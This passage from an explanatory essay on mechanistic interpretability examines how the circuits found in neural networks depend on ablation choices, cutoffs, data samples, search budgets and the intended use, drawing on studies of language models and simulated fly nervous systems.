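Miller and colleagues concluded in 2024 that faithfulness scores reflect researchers' choices about ablation as much as the circuit itself. One such choice is whether to let a circuit use only the edges that the search selected or every edge that leaves any part of the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured how much this choice matters using Miller and colleagues' software, AutoCircuit, which has since made it easier to ablate single edges. For each model, the paper tested both options on the edges shared by the circuits for every kind of prompt. In Pythia-1.4B, these edges alone gave the right word about 12% of the time. With all the other edges from the same parts switched on, accuracy was about 97%. The gap was only 22 percentage points in the smallest model.

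The values that replace the removed connections can matter as much as the cutoff. In the fly model that *FlyHack* studied, a greedy search found no adequate set of up to 60 connections when zeros replaced the rest. When averages from the same clip replaced them, the search usually found an adequate set with only a few connections, because the averages leaked information about the clip. Taking the averages from clips of motion in other directions fixed this. About 16 of the 20 connections with the largest effects were the same with either kind of average, so the leak distorted the ranking of single connections much less than it distorted the search for a set that works alone.

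The scoring rule can also create small circuits. An earlier version of the fly test accepted any set of connections whose output was more than 80% of the full model's, with no upper limit. Greedy search found sets of two to eight connections. Removing most of a network can amplify what is left, and for some sets the output was more than a thousand times too large. When the test also required the output to have the right direction and roughly the right strength, these sets reproduced at most two of the eight clips.

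Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, removed the cutoff from the comparison by using only circuits of equal size. They ran ACDC and three other search methods 30 times each for four tasks in small language models. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. They then counted how often the circuit gave the model's answer on 100 new prompts or, for the greater-than task, a valid answer.

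They paired circuits that the same method had found for the same task. Depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts in 13% to 24% of pairs. Choosing at random would pick the worse circuit in at most half of them, so the score is informative but far from reliable. The average difference in these reversals was one or two percentage points. Each prompt was run with replacement values from three other prompts, so on a task with one answer per prompt, one percentage point is three answers out of 300. Chance probably explains some of the reversals.

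The losses were much larger with zeroing. Geng and colleagues also made circuits by swapping some edges of a published circuit for edges outside it. On the greater-than task, the more faithful of two such circuits did worse on new prompts in 4% of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts. With zeros, this happened in 53% of pairs, slightly more than chance, and the average loss was about 26 points. However, the test on new prompts always used replacement values from other prompts, so some of the 53% is a disagreement between two kinds of ablation, neither of which is the model's normal state.

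Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to what they call context distortion. Replacing the activity outside a circuit changes the inputs of the parts inside it, which may affect one circuit more than another. To test this, they took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts and restored the model's original activity on some of the excluded connections. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on the first set of prompts and also on the second. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded connections, typically 17 connections, was enough.

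The experiment involved trying up to 50 restorations per pair, and restored activity may give a circuit information that it couldn't compute. The results are good evidence that the surroundings affect the ranking, but they don't provide a better score. They also make the circuit's boundary harder to draw. If 17 connections outside two circuits can determine which one scores higher, the behaviour depends on them in some way. They might carry information about the answer, in which case they belong in the circuit. Or they might keep the other parts within their working range, which would make them background support, like a beating heart.

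### Changing the data

The 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* come from five models, five kinds of prompt and three independent draws of prompts of each kind. Four kinds each use words from a single frequency band, ranging from rare to very common, and the fifth mixes the bands. Comparing draws of the same kind shows the effect of changing only the sample of prompts.

In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three draws, compared with 68% to 73% in the smallest model. Performance hardly changed, though. On average for each model, a circuit from one draw was 0.99 to 1.02 times as accurate on another draw's test prompts as on its own. Some of the variation doesn't come from the prompts, since running ACDC again with the same prompts and random seed sometimes returned slightly different edges.

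Word frequency made little further difference. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap between two circuits was 0.385 when both came from the same frequency band and 0.366 when they came from different bands. A researcher who ran the search once on rare words and once on common ones would find two circuits sharing little more than a third of their edges, and might conclude that the model has separate mechanisms for rare and common words. The researcher would need repeated samples from the same band to see that circuits for the same kind of word differ almost as much.

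The data can also affect how large a circuit is at a given cutoff. At the same cutoff, ACDC kept 3.2% of Pythia-1.4B's edges for the rarest band of words and 2.5% for the most common. Circuits found on rarer words were right 92% of the time on more common words, but circuits found on more common words were right only 72% of the time on rarer ones. The larger circuits probably transferred better because they contained most of the edges in the smaller ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment on subject–verb agreement, rarer words didn't consistently give larger circuits, and the difference in transfer was reversed in four of the five models. A claim that rare words need a larger mechanism would therefore not hold across both tasks.

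The edges that enter and leave the circuit are mostly close to the cutoff. The researchers ranked all the edges again with integrated gradients and divided each edge's rank by the number of edges in the ACDC circuit. A result above 1 means the edge would fall outside a circuit of that size. The median was between 1.1 and 3.3, depending on the model, for edges that ACDC had selected for only one kind of prompt, and between 0.39 and 0.50 for edges it had selected for all five kinds. We should expect this if relevance tapers off gradually.

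Retraining a network, unlike changing the cutoff, produces a new network that may have a different mechanism. *FlyHack* examined 50 models with the same wiring, all trained to estimate motion. It looked for small groups of cell types that would preserve the directional preferences of each model's motion-sensing cells. Starting from a core of 21 types, a greedy search succeeded in 25 of the 50 models, usually after adding about seven types. Mi1 was in all 25 successful groups and TmY15 was in 23, but the rest of the membership varied. Someone who studied only one of these models could easily have mistaken its group for the fly's circuit.

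### Claims that survive all three changes

No study has varied the cutoff, the measure and the data together over a wide range. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* comes closest, and its results rule out several common kinds of claim.

A circuit's exact list of edges and its size can both change when any one of the three changes. Claims that an edge is not part of the mechanism are even weaker. An edge's absence from one circuit is very weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, because in the four larger models, between 52% and 79% of edges were missing from at least one of the three draws for the same kind of prompt.

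The claim that a circuit can do the task alone holds on new prompts but not under a different ablation. With replacement values from other prompts, every circuit in the four larger models kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. With averages as the replacement values, the circuits' accuracy ranged from 0.14 to 0.68 across the five models, and with zeros it fell almost to chance in the larger ones. Reports of faithfulness should therefore name the ablation used.

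Claims about the parts with the largest effects hold up better when the cutoff changes. In the copying task, the edges shared by all five kinds of prompt (the shared core) include most of the previous-token and induction heads, the heads expected to do the copying. In Pythia-1.4B, the core included all 25 heads that showed the induction pattern of attention. A separate method also ranks the core's edges well above the cutoff, so a moderately stricter cutoff would probably keep most of them.

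On its own, the shared core recovers 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest, so most of the performance in large models depends on edges that aren't always selected. Researchers can be fairly confident that the core is part of the mechanism even when they can't tell which other edges belong to it.

The fly model gives similar results when the measure changes. *FlyHack* ranked connections by their measured effects under three replacements: zeros, averages from other clips, and activity from a different behaviour. On average, only five to seven connections were in the top 20 under all three. When attribution patching assumed zeroing but the experiment used averages, its ranking of all 604 connections had a correlation of only 0.13 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.87 when the two replacements matched. The strongest connections are easier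 to identify than the size of their effects. The top 20 from the mismatched estimates still included about ten of the true top 20, compared with about thirteen for the matched estimates.

A claim about a set of edges can hold even when claims about the individual edges don't. Geng and colleagues replaced more and more of a published circuit's edges with edges from outside it, keeping the circuit the same size. The table shows how often the resulting circuits gave the right kind of answer on new prompts, averaged over 30 random swaps.

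| Edges swapped | Indirect-object circuit (963 edges) | Greater-than circuit (235 edges) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| One | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| 10% | 87.0% | 93.4% |
| 20% | 66.2% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 53.0% | 55.7% |

Replacing one edge of the indirect-object circuit with a random one makes almost no difference, and with 48 edges replaced the circuit still gives the same answer as the full model about 95% of the time. With half of its edges replaced, it does little better than guessing between the two names. The published edges therefore matter collectively, but a circuit with dozens of wrong edges can score nearly as well as the original, so a good score is weak evidence that any particular edge belongs in the circuit.

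## Reasons for drawing the line in one place

Small changes in the method affect which parts near a cutoff are included, so anyone who reports one circuit needs a reason for their cutoff. Defining the circuit as the smallest one that performs the task doesn't provide that reason, because someone still has to decide how well it must perform. Other proposals base the cutoff on chance, the shape of the measurements, the length of the explanation, how the network was trained, or what people want the circuit for.

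### Better than chance

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied statistical tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers that a compiler had built from a short program, so their true circuits were known. The other four were the indirect-object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small and two circuits from toy transformers, one that continues a repeated sequence (induction) and one that completes the documentation of a Python function (docstring).

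Each test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the data make it implausible. The three strict tests use these:

- **Equivalence:** on a random sentence, the circuit outscores the full model between 40% and 60% of the time.
- **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, the score of what remains has no statistical relation to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing a given edge of the circuit changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge does, in over 90% of comparisons. To get irrelevant edges, the researchers attach a random path to the circuit and remove an edge from that path.

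A circuit passes if the data don't reject the null hypothesis.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test rarely rejects a circuit when run on few sentences. With enough sentences, a circuit must include almost the whole network to pass. In the ten-part network, a circuit that lacks only the part worth 0.02 scores 3.98 on every sentence. The full network always scores higher, so the circuit fails.

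The minimality test, which Shi and colleagues offer as a principled way to set the cutoff in ACDC, mostly checks whether researchers have picked the parts in the right order. Any circuit that adds the ten parts in order from largest effect to smallest passes, wherever it stops, because its weakest member still has a larger effect than anything outside. A circuit that included the part with an effect of 0.02 but left out the one with an effect of 0.3 would fail. In the docstring model, the irrelevant edges had effects close to zero, so a tiny effect was enough to pass. The researchers could still remove a few edges from that circuit without harm, along with about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit.

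Two looser tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But a random 90% of the edges would omit about 96 of the 963 edges in the indirect-object circuit, so the result shows that some of those 963 edges matter. It doesn't show that all of them do, or that no other edges do.

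Random circuits of the same size are even easier to beat, as the study of models that grade text already suggested. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits that handle the difference between living and lifeless things. In each of four models, it selected the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. These circuits scored 86 to 94 percentage points higher than random circuits of equal size, which therefore scored about zero. Circuits chosen at a threshold of 70% or 95% would also have beaten the random ones.

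In a harder test, the animacy study deleted the 20 top-ranked edges in GPT-2 and searched the rest of the network for another circuit. Nothing it found, at any size, had a faithfulness above 0.03. This is good evidence that the 20 edges include something indispensable. It doesn't show that all 20 are indispensable, since deleting a single necessary edge can be enough to disable a circuit.

Comparisons with chance can also mislead when circuits differ in size. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the settings of circuit discovery and counted how often two runs supported different claims about the network. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of discovered pairs and 42% of random pairs supported different claims. Over all sizes, the figures were 73% and 68%. Large random sets lower the second figure, because any random set of 1,000 edges or more touches all 156 heads and MLP layers and so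 supports the same claim.

A different kind of control randomises the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people, and found "responses" because they hadn't corrected for testing many points in the image. Many interpretability methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights. Running the same method on a randomised copy of the network catches such errors, but the paper calls this "a low bar". Several incompatible circuits can pass it, and so can one circuit cut off at several sizes.

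### What the experimenter never removes

Some of a circuit's score may come from components that the search wasn't allowed to remove. *ApproxBrain*, which searches simulated fly nervous systems, always keeps the neurons that receive the stimulus and those that produce the measured response. Without that rule, a search could succeed by removing the neurons that define the task.

In a model of part of the fly's nerve cord, 72 of the 2,488 neurons had this protection. The search removed all the others and lost only 0.051 of the response. But the 72 protected neurons alone gave 0.949 of the response, so there was nothing for the search to find. Two other models gave different results:

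| Model | Protected neurons | Loss with those alone | Neurons added by the search | Loss after adding them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve cord | 72 | 0.051 | None | 0.051 |
| Whole nervous system | 18,752 | 0.746 | 93 | 0.462 |
| Walking | 145 | 0.912 | 3 | 0.017 |

Keeping only the 93 neurons in the second row gave a loss of 0.462, while keeping 788 random neurons, over eight times as many, gave 0.621 at best. The 93 neurons therefore matter to the response. But a loss of 0.462 is still nearly half the response, and the circuit counts as adequate only because the tolerance was 0.5.

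Researchers who leave parts of a transformer running should report a baseline in which only those parts are intact. Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer on, so the relevant baseline for their circuit is GPT-2 small with all its heads ablated and its MLP layers intact. The rescaled faithfulness score starts from the ablated model, so it already includes this baseline if researchers ablate exactly the parts that the search could remove.

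This baseline fixes where the scale begins, but not where a circuit should end. The protected set is also a boundary, which the experimenter chooses before the search. If an experimenter protected the three largest parts of the ten-part network and set a target of 80%, the search would classify the other seven as unnecessary but would not identify the three that met the target, because they were protected from the start.

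### Gaps and bends

The walking model has the kind of gap in relevance between neurons that would settle where to draw the line. Dropping any one of the three added neurons raises the loss from 0.017 to 0.912, which is as bad as dropping all three. Adding 73 random neurons to the three gives a loss of 0.009. Almost any cutoff therefore gives the same circuit, just as almost any cutoff gives the same rooms in Simon's building.

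Even here, the boundary depends slightly on the tolerance. If the permitted loss is 0.05, the three neurons are the only set of their size that *ApproxBrain* found to be good enough. If it is 0.10, two other sets, each missing one of the three, also qualify. Adding a fourth neuron isn't necessary, but it reduces the loss from 0.017 to 0.0004.

A gap like this doesn't always appear. In an earlier version of the nerve-cord model, in which every neuron excited the others, the loss depended on how many neurons were removed and hardly at all on which ones. Removing 24, 95, 142 and 276 neurons gave losses of 0.056, 0.195, 0.333 and 0.490, while removing the same numbers at random gave 0.052, 0.207, 0.309 and 0.502.

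Where the effects taper off, researchers sometimes look for a bend in the curve of faithfulness against size, the point after which extra parts bring much less. The trouble is that some curves seem to bend wherever one stops drawing them. Suppose faithfulness grows with the square root of the number of edges:

$$f(k) = \sqrt{k/N}$$

One common way to locate the bend is to draw a straight line from the start of the curve to its end and find where the curve rises furthest above it. For this curve, that point is always a quarter of the way along the plotted range. The bend is therefore at 8,000 edges if the plot covers circuits of up to 32,000 edges, and at 250 if it stops at 1,000. If the horizontal axis is logarithmic, the curve gets steeper all the way and has no such bend.

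Some bends appear on either kind of axis. In the ordinary version of GPT-2 small, the curve for the indirect-object task is nearly flat between 1,000 and 8,000 edges. But it rises again by 16,000 edges, so a circuit of 8,000 edges doesn't contain the whole mechanism.

A gap in effect sizes can also disappear when the units of analysis change. If three parts have an effect of 1.0 each and twenty parts of one layer have an effect of 0.05 each, the gap is twentyfold. But if effects add up, ablating that whole layer also has an effect of 1.0.

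The same gap also may not suit every input. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* measures how heavy the tail of small scores is by averaging the edges' ranks, weighted by their shares of the total score. In the ten-part network, this average is 2.45, compared with 1 if a single part had all the effect and 5.5 if all ten had equal effects. The paper found that circuits of a fixed size do worse on inputs to which the full model responds weakly, and attributes this to the omitted edges holding a larger share of the total score on those inputs.

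There might still be a principled reason to ignore the tail. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so features overlap slightly, and some weights link unrelated features. An Anthropic post on Transformer Circuits Thread describes such "interference weights" as irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. If researchers could identify and remove them, they might be left with a sparse network of real circuits. That would be a better reason for leaving out a connection than its small size. But a harmful connection still affects the output, so whether to leave it out depends on whether the aim is to explain everything the network does or only what it does well.

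### The cost of saying more

Adding a part to an explanation makes it longer as well as more accurate. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, puts both on one scale. As *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) states it, the best model $M$ of some data $D$ has the smallest total

$$L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

where $L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $L(D \mid M)$ is the number needed to describe the data once the model is known. A part belongs in the circuit if it saves more bits than it costs to state.

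This gives a definite answer for the ten-part network if we assume that "Mary" and "John" are the only possible next words, and that the data are the words the full network samples on a set of sentences. Naming one of the ten parts takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. Adding a part brings the circuit's probabilities closer to the network's, which shortens the record of the sampled words. When the parts are added from largest to smallest, the first shortens the record by 0.69 bits per sentence, the second by 0.14, the fourth by 0.007 and the last by 0.000005.

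| Sentences in the data | Parts worth naming |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 |

The boundary depends on how much data the explanation has to cover. That is reasonable for a scientist with a fixed set of observations, since scarce data can't justify a complicated model. But an experimenter can run a network on as many sentences as they like, and with enough of them every part improves the explanation enough to justify including it. Significance tests behave the same way, since a large enough sample makes even a tiny effect significant.

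The explanation could instead list the relevant parts separately for each sentence. The number of sentences would then not affect the answer, but in this example no part is worth listing, because listing one takes 3.3 bits and even the largest part saves only 0.69. Requiring the explanation to reproduce exact probabilities, rather than sampled words, would move the answer back towards including all ten parts.

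Researchers also have to decide what to describe. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) aims to minimise "mechanistic description length" by splitting a network's weights into simple components. The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) looks for a short description of the pieces of the weights that causally matter each time the network runs. Its developers say they ultimately want a short description of the computation itself, and that the weights are only a stand-in for it. They also say they have no reason to think their measures of simplicity are the best ones. Description length is the most principled of these rules, because it at least explains why a detail about a small part can be true and still not worth mentioning. Researchers who use it have to choose a code and a body of data instead of a cutoff.

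### Training networks with fewer connections

If almost every part of a dense network has some effect, one remedy is to train a network with most connections missing. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

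They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an optimiser looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of at most 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The nodes were single neurons and channels, and the edges were single nonzero weights. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. This ratio was roughly the same across a range of target losses.

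The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, another registers which type they are, and an attention head carries the type to the end of the string. These components have 41 edges in total, so someone who doubts the boundary can examine the 32 outside the circuit one by one. A single attention head in GPT-2 small has 196,608 weights, too many for anyone to examine individually.

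Sparse training makes the disputed region much smaller but doesn't remove it. Gao and colleagues could make their circuits as accurate as they liked by adding edges, so accuracy still depended on circuit size and they still had to choose a target. They also deleted some nodes by hand because the optimiser had kept them despite their negligible effect.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. At a given size, models with sparser weights are less capable. Increasing model size improves both ability and interpretability, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

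The researchers have some evidence that the sparse circuits resemble what dense models do. One sparse circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over the whole text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model fail to close the outer bracket. This happened, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between them. When they changed the quotation-mark channel in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other kind of mark. A second test, on a different task, worked less well. Two tasks in a four-layer model are limited evidence about large dense models.

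Making a model sparse after training may not make its circuits smaller. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a pretrained image classifier, then retrained it to recover accuracy. Among circuits that matched their own models equally well, those in the original model contained 15.0% of its 74,160 nodes on average, and those in the main set of pruned models were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger. The pruned models' circuits had far fewer weights, but only because the whole models did. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead rewrites a dense model's weights as sparse factors, and Zhang notes that work of this kind has found smaller circuits.

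A dense model may also be sparser than it looks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that circuits made of MLP neurons in ordinary language models are as sparse as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) could explain many single weights in sparse models but not in a dense one.

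The most serious doubt concerns the small circuits themselves. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then ran the same circuit search on a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible task of choosing between "he" and "she" took about 10 nodes. Because the search can find a circuit for a task the model doesn't do, the circuits it finds for real tasks may not show how the model does them.

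Another test used sentences with two names, where the model has to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. The search used only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by reading the second name and choosing the other pronoun. When the genders matched, the full model was right 81% of the time. Drori ran the search 100 times, and many of the 77 circuits with a low enough loss gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on those same-gender sentences. These circuits worked differently from the model, even though they were small and accurate on the sentences used in the search.

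Drori blames the search and its ablations rather than sparse training, and warns against judging methods only by how small a circuit they can find for a given loss. A commenter on the post suggested ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the omitted parts, instead of all of them at once, so that a circuit can't rely on errors that happen to cancel.

### What the circuit is for

A cutoff is easier to defend if it follows from the error that someone can tolerate. In the ten-part network, with "Mary" and "John" as the only possible next words, three uses give three different circuits:

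| Use | Requirement | Parts, taking the largest first |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the name | "Mary" stays ahead | 1 |
| Predicting the probability | Within one percentage point of the model's | 5 |
| Removing the preference for "Mary" by ablation | The logit difference falls to zero | 10 |

Other people can check the reason for each of these boundaries. The fly's walking circuit is a less artificial example. Without the fourth neuron, its average loss over 32 random settings of the model was 0.017, well within the tolerance of 0.05, but its worst loss was 0.332. Adding that neuron reduced the worst loss to 0.004. Someone predicting average behaviour could leave the neuron out, but an auditor concerned with the worst case would need it. The auditor might also want more trials, because 32 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 9%, at 95% confidence.

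*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a useful way to state an explanation's purpose. The researcher specifies which questions about the network the explanation must answer and how often each comes up, what form the explanation may take, and how to score its answers. Drori's circuits show why the choice of questions matters. They answer questions about people of opposite genders correctly and questions about people of the same gender wrongly, so they are good explanations only for the first kind of question.

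A realist about boundaries will object that this makes a mechanism's extent depend on the investigator's purpose. That is a real drawback, but a small one where the network has no boundary of its own. A more practical problem is that people often can't state the purpose precisely enough. An auditor looking for unexpected behaviour doesn't know in advance which inputs will matter, or how much error is tolerable on them. Circuits also get reused, and one that was drawn to predict a name may later be cited as "the" mechanism in an argument about editing the model. Several circuits may also serve the same purpose equally well.

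### Leaving the line out

The remaining option is to publish the whole curve of faithfulness against size, or a graph with a weight on every edge, and let readers choose the cutoff they need. This leaves out less information than any single circuit does. The benchmark that scores methods on circuits of ten sizes already encourages this.

A curve still depends on how the circuits were searched for. *ApproxBrain*'s first search of the nerve-cord model removed at most three neurons per step and could test 150 sets. It reported that 2,487 of the 2,488 neurons were necessary at every tolerance from 0.05 to 0.7, but this flat line reflected only the limits of the search. With larger steps and 400 tests, the number fell from 2,487 at a tolerance of 0.05 to 2,212 at 0.5. A published curve is therefore an upper limit on circuit size, and readers need to know the baseline and the search budget to interpret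 it. For transformers, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) replaced the usual greedy choice of edges with an integer program that finds the highest-scoring set within a given budget, so the same edge scores can produce different curves.

A weighted graph has the further problem that weights on single parts leave out how the parts combine. *ApproxBrain* measures this for a pair of parts with

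$$\gamma_{ij} = D(\varnothing) + D(\{i,j\}) - D(\{i\}) - D(\{j\})$$

where $D$ is the loss after removing the listed parts. In the three-part network with output $3 \times \max(A,B) + C$, the value for A and B is 3, because the pair matters and neither part does alone. If both are necessary, as in $3 \times \min(A,B) + C$, the value is −3. Adding these numbers to the graph would distinguish parts that replace each other from parts that need each other. But GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, and if any one of three parts is enough, every pair among them scores zero.

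Even a complete set of relevance weights would not show what operation each part performs or how the operations fit together. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate three claims that researchers tend to run together: that a part affects the behaviour, that it performs a particular operation, and that the operations fit together in a particular way. Ablation supports the first claim. For the second, researchers have to say what they think a part does and predict which quantities later in the network should change when they disturb it and which shouldn't. Knowing what each part does still doesn't establish the third.

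Their example comes from the mouse brain. While a mouse waits to make a movement, the activity of neurons on both sides of its motor cortex predicts the movement. Each side might sustain this activity alone, the two might hold duplicate copies, or each might need the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, the activity there was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. So either side can sustain the activity, and an intact side can restore the other. Measuring the effect of silencing each side separately would not have revealed this.

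Similarly, GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when its name mover heads are removed. A graph that weighted each head separately would include both groups without showing that one can stand in for the other. To find that out, researchers have to choose which heads to remove together, which requires a hypothesis about how the heads are organised.
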